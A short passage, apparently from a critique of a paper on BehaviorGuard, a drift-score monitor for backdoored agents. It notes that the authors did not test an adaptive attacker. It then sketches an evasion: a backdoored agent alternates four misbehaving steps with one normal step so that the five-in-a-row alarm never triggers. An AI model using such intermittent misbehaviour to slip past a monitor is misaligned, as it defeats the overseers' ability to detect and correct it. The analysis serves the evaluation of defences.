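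Yu and colleagues haven't tested BehaviorGuard against an attacker who tries to keep the drift score low, and leave this to future work. With the published settings, an attacker might not need to lower most of the scores. If a backdoored agent repeatedly misbehaved for four steps and then acted normally for one, its score would never exceed the alarm level five times in a row, as long as the normal steps stayed below that level. A humanoid might recover its balance during the normal steps, but a marine that walked away from the battle four-fifths of the time would still deprive its team of a fighter.
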